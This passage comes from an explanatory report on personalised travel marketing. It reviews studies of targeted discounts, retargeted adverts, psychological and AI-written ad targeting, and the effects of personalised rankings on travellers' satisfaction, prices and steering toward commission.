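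No single discount for everyone could meet that budget. Giving each customer the best discount that would not lose money on them achieved 37% of the maximum possible extra purchases. The method that compares value per euro across customers, and adjusts its cut-off as they arrive, achieved 99.75%. In the best plan, about a fifth of customers got no discount.

The 99.75% figure shows that the method solves the knapsack problem almost perfectly if the predictions are right, but not whether they are right, because the "greatest possible number" comes from the same predictions. The researchers also ran the method on simulated customers and on public data from an email campaign. They did not try the personalised discounts on live customers, which they name as the next step.

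Both studies counted purchases, revenue and the cost of the promotion, but neither measured satisfaction. Goldenberg and colleagues write that their approach "creates more value to the customers", and it may do so in the long run, if the alternative is to have no promotion at all. But in their trial, everyone in group B could have the free benefit, while more than half of group D never saw it. Neither study followed customers to the hotel, where a discount might have led someone to take a trip she regrets, or the free lunch might have greatly improved her holiday. Comparing the review scores of guests in the four groups would have been an easy way to start measuring the effect on satisfaction.

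### Adverts for the hotel you looked at

Many visitors never return to a company's site, so a company that wants to reach them has to do so elsewhere. One way is retargeting, which means showing past visitors adverts on other websites. Lambrecht and Tucker (2013), in *When Does Retargeting Work?*, describe how it worked at the time.

Say Ruth opens the page of a hotel in Porto on a travel company's site. The page contains an invisible one-pixel image, and when her browser loads it, an advertising network records that the browser has viewed that hotel. A cookie, a small file on her computer, lets the network recognise the browser later. The next day she reads an online newspaper that sells some of its advertising space through the same network. The network finds the cookie and fills the space with an advert for the travel company. If she then books on the company's site, the network records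 the purchase alongside the adverts she saw, and usually stops showing them unless she returns to the site.

The advert can be general, such as a photograph of a beach with the company's logo. In dynamic retargeting, the network instead assembles an advert on the spot, showing the hotel the traveller viewed and a few similar ones. Lambrecht and Tucker quote a 2010 industry blog's claim that these personalised adverts were four times as effective as general retargeted ones.

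Lambrecht and Tucker tested that idea with data from a travel company that sold hotel stays and package holidays. The 21-day experiment covered 77,937 people who had looked at a particular hotel on the company's site and later visited a site where an advertising network placed adverts. The network counted browser profiles, so someone with a phone and a laptop may appear twice. Each day, the network randomly assigned a person to see either general adverts, with a beach and the company's logo, or specific ones, with a hotel the person had viewed and three others similar in location and star rating. It showed more than 149,000 general adverts and 161,000 specific ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 people clicked on either kind, so the researchers measured whether people bought something from the company's site on the day they saw the advert.

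On average, people were about one percentage point less likely to buy on a day when they saw a specific advert than when they saw a general one, allowing for the other adverts they had seen. That is a large difference because few people buy on any given day. In the study's main model, which is based on the time until each person buys, the rate of purchase was about two thirds lower with specific adverts.

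They then separated people by whether they had visited a travel review site such as Tripadvisor. Before such a visit, the general adverts clearly did better. After it, the specific adverts no longer did worse in a plain comparison of purchase rates. In the statistical model, however, the estimated purchase rate with specific adverts was 74% below the rate with general ones before the visit and still 42% below it afterwards. The specific adverts did better only on days when people who had already visited a review site were also browsing travel pages.

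The researchers' explanation is that people start with a broad wish, such as a relaxing holiday, and only later settle on details such as a large pool near the beach. A picture of one hotel is of little use to someone who hasn't decided on the region. If they are right, an advert for the riverside hotel would have little effect on Ruth while she is choosing between Porto and Lisbon, but more once she has started reading guests' reviews of the breakfast.

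People who choose to visit a review site may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 162 people recruited online imagined planning a beach holiday. Some were asked to imagine that they had no destination in mind, and others that they wanted a hotel in Hawaii with a very large pool. Each then saw one advert and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to visit the company's site and book. Those with no destination in mind gave the general advert 5.2 and the specific one 4.6. Those who wanted the Hawaii hotel gave the general advert 4.2 and the specific one 5.6. This supports the explanation, although the participants were not paying for a real holiday. The specific advert also made people more worried about their privacy (4.2 against 3.7 on the researchers' scale).

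The field experiment had no group that saw no adverts, so it compares two kinds of retargeting but can't show whether either led to any bookings. Because the network chose the type of advert by day, the same person could see a general advert one day and a specific one the next, and the researchers had to adjust for what people had seen before. They also did not know which hotels the adverts showed. Specific adverts were more cluttered than general ones because a template had to fit four hotels into one small space, so part of the difference may be due to design. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and networks may now be better at choosing which hotel to show and when.

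The data also suggest why companies tend to overrate retargeting. About 10% of the people in the experiment bought something in the three weeks, compared with 2% of everyone who saw any of the company's adverts. People qualified for the retargeted adverts by looking at a hotel on the company's own site, and people who do that are more likely to book anyway, like the loyal customers in the worked example. A company that credits the adverts with the whole difference will therefore overrate them.

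### What later retargeting trials found

Later trials come from other kinds of shop. In *Retargeting Using Advertising and Promotions*, Gopalakrishnan and Park (2021) ran an experiment with an online retailer of personal care products in Asia. They chose 14,506 customers who had put something in their shopping cart between 4 and 28 days earlier and left without paying. This time, one group got no message. The second got a text message reminding them of an item in the cart. The third and fourth got the same reminder with $3 or $6 off a purchase of at least $20.

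The reminder alone had no measurable effect on average. It brought back 22% more of the people who had abandoned their carts more than two weeks earlier, but they did not buy more. Compared with the plain reminder, $3 off raised the share of people who bought something by 56%, and $6 off by 155%. More than 70% of that increase came from people buying things that were already in their carts. Only the larger discount increased revenue per customer. The researchers don't report profit, and $6 off a $20 purchase is a large discount. The groups differed very little over the following two weeks, so the discounts do not seem to have simply brought purchases forward.

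This was a single text message during a three-day campaign, which may be too little to show what repeated adverts can do. Gopalakrishnan and Park discuss other trials with less negative results. In a four-week trial for home-improvement products by Sahni and colleagues (2019), retargeted adverts brought back 14.6% more of the people who had only visited the site, but only 5.4% more of those who had left a full cart. Another trial, by Li and colleagues (2021), found that adverts sent within an hour of someone leaving a cart could reduce purchases, while adverts sent one to three days later increased them. A company that emails Ruth ten minutes after she closes the page might therefore put her off a booking she was about to make.

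Customers can also learn how to trigger discounts. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues (also described by Gopalakrishnan and Park), a shopping platform sent discounts to people who had left things in their carts. Sales went up, but some customers began leaving things in their carts to get the discount. A travel site that discounts every abandoned booking would encourage the same behaviour, although people who book once or twice a year have less chance to discover it.

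Where the advert appears matters too. *Combining Ad Targeting Techniques* reports a large field experiment in which a car manufacturer's retargeted adverts worked better on pages whose content matched the advert. On those pages, adverts inviting people to customise a car did best. The researchers measured website visits, engagement and early signs of interest rather than sales, but the result fits Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that adverts for specific hotels did best while people were browsing travel pages.

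### Matching the message to the personality

A company could also tailor the wording of a message to the reader's personality, which marketing researchers call psychological targeting. An outgoing traveller might get an email about Porto's bars and street festivals, and a shy one might get an email about a quiet flat with a view. None of the trials below involved travel.

The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but advertisers could target people who had liked particular pages. The researchers used a database of millions of users' likes and personality test scores to find likes that correlated with certain traits. For example, liking the science-fiction series "Stargate" correlated with introversion, and liking "Making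 People Laugh" with extraversion.

In the first of three experiments, researchers wrote adverts for a British beauty retailer, some for extraverted women and some for introverted women, and showed both kinds to both groups for a week. The adverts reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advert that matched their supposed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. In the second experiment, matched adverts for a crossword app led to 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ones. Almost all of that effect came from people who scored low on openness, a trait that covers curiosity and a liking for novelty. The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to an audience that the researchers had found to be introverted. Of the people reached by an advert that began "Phew! Hard day?", 0.37% installed the game, compared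 with 0.32% for the company's usual advert, which promised intense action.

The gain of one and a half times is small in absolute terms. In the beauty experiment, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matching advert, and about 10 in every 100,000 after a mismatched one. The retailer would have to match the advert for roughly 19,000 people to get one more sale. That can still be worth doing, because online adverts are cheap and the retailer would have to pay for them anyway. But the retailer is far from knowing which words will make a particular person buy.

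The third experiment's result could also simply mean that the "Hard day?" advert was better. The researchers say additional analyses make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their first two experiments avoid the problem because each advert went to both audiences.

A more serious doubt is that Facebook can show two adverts with the same target audience to different people within it. Each time a user is due to see an advert, the platform runs an auction, and the winner depends on how much the advertiser bids and how likely the user is to respond. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the audiences in 181,890 of the A/B tests that advertisers run on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's owner, to choose between versions of a campaign. In 22% of the comparisons of audience traits, the two groups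 differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a difference that matters. In Meta's other kind of test, which compares people who can be shown a campaign with a random group who cannot, the groups differed by that much in only 0.16% of comparisons.

Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they describe the uneven audiences as intentional. An advertiser who wants to know which campaign will do better on Facebook needs a result that includes Facebook's choice of audience, and the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers with that goal to keep using the tests. The uneven audiences are a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the ad's wording worked. A test can be set up so that the audiences match, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all of Burtch and colleagues' conditions.

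Their data come from 2025, so they do not show that the experiments of Matz and colleagues had the same problem. But the crossword adverts did reach uneven groups. The advert for open-minded people reached 29,277 of them and 8,926 people low on openness, while the advert for people low on openness reached 18,210 open-minded people and 27,763 of its intended audience. If Facebook was better at finding likely buyers for a matching advert, some of the gain that the researchers credited to the wording came from the delivery system. A travel company might not care, since it gets the bookings either way. Lambrecht and Tucker's experiment is less open to this problem, because their network chose the type of advert at random and paid a fixed rate for the space, without an auction.

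### Messages written by AI

Writing a separate advert for every type of person used to be expensive, which limited this kind of targeting. A large language model can now write hundreds of versions for almost nothing. Several recent experiments test whether these matched messages are more persuasive.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested iPhone adverts that ChatGPT wrote to suit different personalities. People rated an advert as more effective when it matched how extraverted or open they were. For an advert aimed at extraverts, a participant who was one standard deviation more extraverted was willing to pay about $33 more for the phone. The equivalent for openness was $19, which could have been due to chance. Participants stated a price in a survey and did not have to buy the phone.

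Researchers have run similar tests on political adverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), between 440 and 804 British participants per study each rated the persuasiveness of ten adverts, laid out like Facebook posts, from 1 to 5. To justify using ratings, the paper cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people think a message is and their attitudes or intentions. Perceived persuasiveness therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. The paper also argues that clicks are a suitable measure for shopping but not for political ideas. By that reasoning, a test of hotel adverts should measure what people do. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports that people find adverts matched to their openness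 more persuasive, and that telling them about the targeting did not remove this advantage.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human copywriters in two experiments. In the first, 400 people chose between adverts written to suit their personality, some by a language model and some by human experts. They picked the AI's 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. In the second, with 800 people, the adverts instead used general techniques of persuasion, such as citing an authority, saying that many others had bought the product, or stressing its scarcity. People preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. Those who correctly guessed that an advert came from an AI liked it less, but 29.4% of them chose it anyway.

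In both experiments, participants chose the advert they preferred from a pair, without having to buy anything. An earlier version of the first experiment appeared in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the tie with human experts is probably out of date. Neither experiment compared a matched advert with an equally good general one, so they don't show how much the matching adds. Studies that made this comparison had mixed results, according to the review by Meguellati and colleagues. In one of the studies they cite, AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but personalised ones did only slightly better than a well-written general message. In another, GPT-4 persuaded people about as well as political campaign professionals did, and adapting its messages to the reader brought limited gains on average. The results look stronger for AI that has information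 about the person it is talking to and can respond to their arguments in a conversation.

This suggests that a travel company would gain more from writing Ruth a good email than from guessing her personality, particularly when the guess rests on three work trips. The company could check this cheaply by randomly splitting visitors who have left into three equal groups. It would send one group its best general email, send another an email matched to each person's guessed personality, and send the third nothing, then compare how many bookings each group makes and doesn't cancel.

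## Are people more satisfied when recommendations are personalised?

An email may get Ruth to book a trip to Porto, but she may not be glad she booked when she comes home. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are, or watch what they do after buying, such as returning the goods or buying again. They can also estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays. If Ruth would pay up to €700 for a flat that costs her €600, her surplus is €100.

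Satisfaction ratings and prices paid can lead to different conclusions about whether personalisation helps. A traveller might rate a site's suggestions 6 out of 7 and still pay €50 more than she would have paid without them. The best evidence comes from online shops, where personalisation seems to give customers a modest benefit. For travel, there is a simulation of hotel bookings in which travellers end up worse off, and some surveys about hypothetical trips.

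### Returns and repeat purchases at a furniture shop

Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, tested personalisation on 9 million consumers at Wayfair, a large American online furniture shop where Zuber works. The experiment ran from January 2020 to December 2021, whereas a similar test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba lasted seven hours. Wayfair randomly assigned people to see products ranked either by overall popularity or in a way that took account of their own browsing. With the personalised ranking, someone who had clicked on blue dining chairs would find blue chairs near the top on her next visit.

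In the headline results, people in the personalised group were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. The researchers take both as signs that people got furniture that suited them better, but the detailed results are more modest.

The 10% reduction in returns applies only to people in the personalised group who bought an item the algorithm had picked for them. People in that group who bought something else returned their purchases about as often as people who saw the bestsellers, so the effect on the whole group must be smaller than 10%. Returns were also rare. About 6.1% of purchases in the bestseller group were returned, against about 5.6% of the personalised items, or roughly one fewer return per 180 purchases.

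The site randomly assigned who saw personalised rankings, but shoppers chose whether to buy a personalised item. Those who knew exactly what they wanted may have been more likely to buy one, and more likely to keep whatever they bought. If that fully explained the result, the less certain shoppers who bought other things should have returned more than the bestseller group, and they didn't. So the personalised items probably suited people a little better, unless they made up only a small share of purchases, in which case this comparison would miss the difference between shoppers.

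The two groups did not differ in repeat purchases a week after the first purchase. After 30 to 500 days, the odds of a repeat purchase were between 2.2% and 3.9% higher in the personalised group, and the increase after a year was 2.3%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 67.4% of chair buyers in the bestseller group bought again within a year, and raising the odds by 2.3% takes that to about 67.9%. Satisfaction may not explain all of this increase of half a percentage point. People often buy one or two dining chairs to try them and later order the rest, and a page based on their past clicks may just make the same chairs easier to find.

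Korganbekova and Zuber found no sign that personalisation pushes people towards products with higher margins, as regulators have worried it does. Buyers in the personalised group chose items that cost 0.5% more, but the profit on their purchases was not clearly different. Wayfair gained mainly because people bought more often. They also spent 3.6% fewer days searching before they bought.

Wayfair's personalisation depends on recognising returning shoppers. Apple's Safari browser may delete a site's record of a visitor after seven days without a visit, and the median gap between visits by chair shoppers was eight days. To estimate the effect on customers, the researchers retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of browsing and simulated how people would shop with the resulting rankings. The algorithm's accuracy fell by nearly half, and the estimated benefit to consumers fell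 from $25 to $18. People who care most about price lost the most.

That is a model's estimate for dining chairs, and it compares good personalisation with poor personalisation rather than with no personalisation. It also assumes that sellers keep their prices the same, an assumption that matters a great deal for hotels.

### What shoppers gain in money

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list. People who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers then used a model of how people search to infer the retailer's aims from its rankings. They found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus.

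In terms of the Porto hotel example, this retailer's weight w on commission was above zero but too low to cancel out the customer's gain. The researchers suggest that retailers may have good reason to put customers first, because satisfied customers stay and spend more over the years. That reason is probably stronger for a shop people use every month than for a site where Ruth books a holiday once a year.

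Customers of this retailer searched more when rankings were personalised, while Wayfair's customers finished searching sooner. Purchases rose in both cases, and both research teams concluded that customers benefited. The amount of searching is therefore a poor measure of satisfaction by itself, since someone may look at more pages because they interest her or because she can't find what she wants.

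Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, ran a randomised experiment on the website of an American clothing retailer. Each extra product page viewed because of a recommendation raised the probability of a purchase by 15% and lowered the price paid by $1.59. Recommendations helped people find cheaper clothes and replaced some of their browsing through category pages. The researchers estimated the total surplus at $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. The retailer gained two thirds of this as extra revenue, and customers gained one third, about 1.3% of sales, through lower prices. The customers' share excludes any benefit from clothes that fit better or look nicer.

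Researchers usually estimate consumer surplus by inferring what a product is worth to people from what they click on and buy. This is a bigger weakness for holidays than for clothes. If Ruth books a flat because of a flattering photograph, her booking counts as evidence that she likes the flat, even if there is a building site next door that she didn't know about.

### What changes when the product is a hotel room

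Wayfair's customers can return a chair they dislike, which limits the harm from a poor recommendation and lets the company learn that it was poor. Ruth has no such option for her four nights in Porto. Repeat purchases are also a poor measure of satisfaction in travel, since she might love Porto and never go back because there are other cities to see.

The gains in review scores look small. The Airbnb ranking model that gave extra weight to well-reviewed homes barely changed the average trip rating. Ratings on such sites tend to cluster near the top, so even a real improvement in satisfaction may raise them only slightly.

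Buyers who learn the quality of something only by using it are also easier to mislead. Peitz and Sobolev (2022), in *Inflated Recommendations*, model a single seller of such a product, who recommends it to some customers and not to others. Some customers in the model are flexible and others are picky. Suppose a flexible traveller values a night at a hotel at €100, while a picky one values it at €140 if it suits her and €40 if it doesn't. The hotel wants to charge everyone €100. It could recommend itself only to the 30 picky travellers it suits. But it earns more if it also recommends itself to 20 whom it doesn't suit, because the average value among those 50 is still exactly €100:

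(30 × €140 + 20 × €40) ÷ 50 = €100

A picky traveller who understands all this will still accept the recommendation, although she has a 40% chance of paying €100 for a night worth €40 to her. (The prices and numbers of travellers here are invented.) In *Inflated Recommendations*, this strategy is the most profitable if picky customers are a small enough share of the market. The model has only one seller, so it fits a hotel chain recommending its own hotels better than a booking site that lists hundreds of competing hotels.

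### Better matches and higher prices

Hotels can also change their prices in response to personalisation, and Kaye (2023) estimates the effects of this in *The Personalization Paradox*. Kaye used records of hotel searches on Expedia from 2013, when the site's default ranking was not personalised. Some of the records came from an experiment in which Expedia listed hotels in random order, so Kaye could separate a hotel's appeal from the advantage of its position.

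Kaye trained four ranking systems, each with more information than the one before. The first used only hotel features. The second added details of the search, such as the length of stay and whether children were coming. The third added the customer's location, and the fourth, the most personalised, added past purchases. Kaye then simulated how travellers would search and book under each system, first with prices fixed and then with every hotel free to choose its most profitable price. The table compares the results for personalised rankings with those for Expedia's default.

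| | Prices stay fixed | Hotels change their prices |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus, as a share of booking revenue | +2.3% | −5% |
| Hotel profits | Little change | +4.9% |
| Bookings | Little change | −4.5% |

Scaled up to all of Expedia's 2013 bookings, travellers' gain is about $0.9 billion in one case and their loss is about $2 billion in the other. Travellers lose nearly twice as much as hotels gain, partly because some travellers stop booking.

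Kaye explains the mechanism with an imaginary Elvis-themed hotel. If the site shows it to everybody, the hotel has to charge a price that appeals to people who don't care about Elvis, say $120 a night. If the site shows it mainly to Elvis fans, the hotel can charge $160. The fans get a hotel they like better but pay $40 more. This differs from personalised pricing because everyone who books pays the same $160.

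These are the most directly relevant figures on how personalised hotel rankings affect travellers' surplus, but they come from a simulation based on old data. The simulation also assumes that hotels work out how the ranking has changed their customers and raise prices accordingly. A small guesthouse might not notice, and a hotel that charges the same price on several sites would respond less to a change on one of them. Rankings can also push prices down, since a hotel that cuts its price may move up the page. Kaye plans to test a personalised ranking that gives more weight to price, which might keep the better matches without the higher prices.

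### When there aren't enough good rooms

A film service can recommend the same film to a million people, but only one family at a time can stay in a holiday flat. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) shows mathematically why this limit changes the case for personalisation.

In their model, the value of a place to a traveller has two parts. Quality is the same for everyone, and fit depends on the person:

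value = (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

The number ρ (rho) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much tastes differ. At 0 everyone wants the same places, and at 1 only personal fit matters. A public ranking gives people information about quality, and a personalised recommendation adds information about fit.

Suppose three flats are left in Porto for the last week of October, and Tom, Aisha and Ruth book in that order. The scores below are invented, and each is the sum of a flat's quality and its fit with the traveller.

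| Traveller | River flat (quality 5) | Market flat (quality 4) | Garden flat (quality 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Aisha | 5 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Ruth | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

If the site ranks the flats only by quality, Tom, who books first, takes the river flat, Aisha takes the market flat and Ruth is left with the garden flat. They score 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6. Handing out the flats at random would also give an average of 6, because the three flats have the same total quality however they are assigned. The ranking only helps Tom at Ruth's expense. If the site also shows each traveller how well the flats fit them, Tom chooses the market flat, Aisha the garden flat and Ruth the river flat. They score 8, 7 and 9, so all three are better off.

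Besbes and colleagues prove that this holds in general when each place can take only one traveller and there are as many travellers as places. Public rankings then add nothing to the average, however accurate they are. In a large market, personalised recommendations add approximately

ρ × σ × √(2 ln n)

where σ (sigma) is how widely fit varies and n is the number of places. The gain is larger when tastes differ more. It also grows with the number of places, but slowly, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 places adds only about 15%. The site doesn't need perfect knowledge of its customers either. If its errors in judging fit vary as much as fit itself does, it still delivers about 71% of the gain.

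The result for public rankings depends on every place being taken. If half of Porto's holiday flats are empty in February, a ranking by quality can help everyone avoid the worst ones. Real hotels also have many rooms, so a popular one can take more people before it fills up. But the argument seems right for holiday rentals in a busy week, and it is a reason to prefer personal rankings to popularity lists, regardless of their effect on a company's sales.

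Who benefits from the better matches depends on prices. When the researchers let sellers set prices, sellers captured nearly all the gain if there were at least as many travellers as places. If there were more places than travellers, competition kept prices down and travellers kept the gain. By that logic, personalisation does more for Ruth in February than in August. Travellers do worse in Kaye's simulation, because personalisation itself weakens competition by sending each hotel the guests who are least put off by its price. Kaye also found that travellers lost less when hotels had unlimited capacity, so both studies suggest that scarcity helps hotels keep the benefits.

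### What travellers say about suggestions from AI

Most of the direct evidence on travellers' satisfaction comes from asking people about AI chatbots, and most of those people only imagined a trip. *ChatGPT for Trip Planning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments from February 2023, each with between 130 and 333 Americans recruited through an online panel. In most of them, participants imagined planning a visit to Hong Kong and read ChatGPT's suggestions. Some saw only the full list, while others also saw ChatGPT cut it down to four places. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the recommendations from 1 to 7.

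| Participants | Suggestions in the full list | Satisfaction with the full list | Satisfaction after ChatGPT cut it to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 15 or 30 | 6.08 | 5.71 |
| 326 | 15 or 30 | 5.99 | 5.73 |
| 315 in two groups | 16 | 6.20 | 5.56 |
| | 8 | 5.90 | 6.05 |

People were less satisfied when ChatGPT shortened a long list. With a list of eight, the difference was small and could be chance. In another experiment, 130 people imagined a trip to Key West in Florida and saw 15 suggestions. Those who picked three themselves rated their intention to visit at 5.77, compared with 4.99 for those for whom ChatGPT picked three. Shin and colleagues conclude that it is best for AI to supply ideas and for people to narrow them down.

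That may be good advice, but the experiments don't show that people dislike personalised choices. ChatGPT had no information about the participants, so it couldn't match its four places in Hong Kong to their tastes. People also naturally want to visit places they have just picked. To test personalised narrowing, the researchers would have had to tell ChatGPT what each person liked before it shortened the list. Even the least satisfied groups gave scores above 5.5 out of 7.

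*Travel Recommendations of Tomorrow* reports similar results from interviews with 19 people in the UK who were planning a real leisure trip within three months and had used AI for it or meant to. Many treated the chatbot as an enjoyable place to start, then checked what it told them. One compared an attraction's opening times with its official website, and others used search engines or Tripadvisor. They accepted the extra work. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the interviews show how some interested people use AI but not how common this is.

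The same researchers then surveyed 496 Americans about an imagined trip to Paris. People who thought the AI's recommendations were good felt less overloaded with information, and those who felt less overloaded were more satisfied with their decision. Finding the decision difficult did not make people less satisfied. Nobody in the study planned the trip without AI, so we can't tell from it whether AI made anyone happier. Someone who likes chatbots may also give them high marks on every question. The respondents also travelled unusually often. About 55% said they travelled every two months and another 26% every month, while Ruth has one or two holidays a year.

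Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *ChatGPT personalized and humorous recommendations*, compared styles of reply in experiments with 152 to 404 people each. People who imagined a trip to Paris rated their satisfaction at 5.68 out of 7 for replies in a personalised style and 5.00 for jokey ones. That gap could simply mean that the jokes lowered satisfaction. The largest experiment, about restaurants in Chicago, supports this reading, because the personalised and plain replies both scored 5.61 and the jokey one 5.05.

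Among people who had used ChatGPT before, the personalised reply raised their intention to visit a restaurant from 5.38 to 5.89, although their satisfaction was not clearly higher. But Kim and colleagues personalised only the wording and did not match the restaurants to anyone's tastes, so we can learn little from their results about what a recommender system does.

### Two claims that people repeat

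In February 2026, Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2026) summarised Shin and colleagues' experiments. Two days later, Hospitality.today's *AI as travel inspiration, not final authority* (2026) reported to hoteliers that satisfaction declines when AI narrows down choices. The article names the journal but omits that the trips were imaginary and the experiments were three years old. The ChatGPT of February 2023 had no information from after 2021 and couldn't show pictures of hotels, which were two of the researchers' reasons for expecting people to distrust it. Today's assistants can search the web and show photographs, so the experiments should be repeated before anyone designs a booking site around them.

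Companies and researchers also cite Netflix. Kim and colleagues, citing a 2020 piece by Chong, write that Netflix achieved about 80% of its streaming time through personalised recommendations, which they say highlights "user satisfaction with AI-driven content delivery". Even if accurate, the figure measures how people found a film, not whether they enjoyed it. Someone who gives up and watches whatever is at the top of the screen adds to the 80% just as much as someone who finds a new favourite. The figure also doesn't show what people would have watched otherwise. Booking sites could produce an equally impressive number by counting bookings from the first page of results, but it wouldn't measure whether people enjoyed their holidays.

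### Feeling in control

Satisfaction may depend partly on whether people feel they made the choice. Gennen (2026) tested this with 122 people for a master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Ethical customisation in AI travel booking*. Some saw a standard page in the style of Booking.com, while others saw the same kind of page with sliders for how much they cared about the environment, data privacy and social impact.

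The sliders gave people a greater sense of control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied, but the sliders did not directly increase satisfaction. The evidence that feeling in control increases satisfaction is weaker than the evidence that the sliders increase the feeling of control, because Gennen randomly assigned which page people saw but not how much control they felt. People who like a page for other reasons may also say that they feel in control of it. Gennen also found that the survey's measures of control, trust and ethical fit overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

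The thesis advises companies to make such controls visible because this may have a psychological effect even before anyone uses them. This is a cheap improvement for a company that wants satisfied customers. But it raises only perceived autonomy, because a traveller who never moves a slider has not used it to choose anything.

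## Do rankings steer travellers towards options that pay the company more?

A traveller who doesn't use the sliders or filters sees hotels in the site's default order, which commission can influence. Steering means ordering or describing options so that customers choose the ones that pay the company more. Rankings can steer travellers only if a hotel's position on the page changes what people book, which is hard to measure because sites tend to put good hotels near the top.

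### What a high place is worth

The best evidence comes from visitors to Expedia who saw hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013, about a third of them with random lists. Random lists generally lead to fewer bookings, but Expedia uses them to train its ranking model on clicks that its earlier rankings have not distorted, as Ursu explained in an earlier draft.

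In a randomly ordered list, a hotel's position has nothing to do with its quality, so any extra clicks near the top come from the position itself, which is called the position effect. A hotel in one of the first five positions was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below 20th. The advantage was less than 3 points for positions 6 to 10 and kept shrinking further down the list.

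Hotels near the top also got more bookings, but only because more people clicked on them. Once someone had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list, whether second or twenty-fifth, made no measurable difference to their decision. This limits steering, because a site can get Ruth to look at a hotel in Porto that she would otherwise have missed, but the hotel still has to appeal to her.

In Expedia's normal order, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, because Expedia had put more suitable hotels there. A researcher with only the normal data would mistake some of the effect of a hotel's own appeal for an effect of its position. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each position further down the list costs a traveller the equivalent of $1.92 on average, while earlier estimates made without randomly ordered lists were as high as $35.

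Expedia released only searches in which the person clicked on at least one hotel, and included disproportionately many that ended in a booking. Comparisons between positions in the ranking are therefore more reliable than the totals.

### Ranking for travellers and ranking for revenue

Greminger (2021, last revised March 2026) used the same random lists in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* to find out which hotels gain most from a high place. Cheaper hotels gain more, as do hotels with more stars, better reviews or better locations. Moving up one place raises the chance of a booking by 0.013 percentage points for a fairly cheap hotel (at the 10th percentile of prices), and by about 0.0025 points for a fairly expensive one (at the 90th percentile) with the same other features.

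These numbers are tiny for a single search, but they add up over many searches. Suppose a site moves the cheap hotel up ten places and the expensive one down ten. Over 10,000 searches, the cheap hotel gains about 13 bookings and the expensive one loses two or three. If both hotels pay the same percentage in commission, the site earns more from this change unless the expensive hotel costs more than five times as much as the cheap one.

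Greminger then built a model of how people scroll, click and book. In this model, the effort of seeing one more hotel is equivalent to only about two cents, but many people still stop early because they expect to gain even less from the next hotel. Greminger simulated three ways of ordering hotels and compared each with random order.

| Compared with random order | Expedia's order in 2012–13 | Order designed for travellers | Order designed for revenue |
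|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Gain to each traveller who books | $2.15 | $12.20 | $9.30 |

A ranking designed to raise revenue still gives travellers about three quarters of the gain they would get from a ranking designed to benefit them. Greminger concludes that the conflict between the two aims is limited, and that regulators may be worrying too much about sites exploiting people who don't know how a ranking works.

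Judging the two new orders against random order seems too generous to the sites. Both help travellers by that measure, but nobody proposes that Expedia should list hotels at random. The revenue order leaves each person who books $2.90 worse off than the best order for travellers would. The site also has a strong reason to choose the revenue order, because ranking for travellers would reduce its revenue by about 4%.

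Other researchers found sharper conflicts in the same data. According to Greminger, Ursu's published study found that ordering hotels by their appeal to travellers lowered revenue in three of four destinations, and Compiani and colleagues (2024) found that an order designed for revenue left travellers much worse off. Both studies used models in which people see the whole list at once. Greminger's model, in which people have to scroll, better reproduces how bookings fall down the list, which is a good reason to prefer it here. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* also found that sites and travellers can share an interest, since ranking hotels by their value to travellers can significantly raise a site's revenue. It combined about a million sessions from the booking site Travelocity with randomised experiments on a hotel search application.

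Greminger assumes that every hotel pays the same percentage in commission, so the simulation tests whether a site would favour expensive hotels, but not whether it would favour a hotel that pays 18% over one that pays 15%. Greminger notes that if commission rates differed, the size of the conflict would depend on how good the better-paying hotels are. The simulation also leaves out ranking positions that hotels pay for as adverts.

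### A pretend shop with four ranking rules

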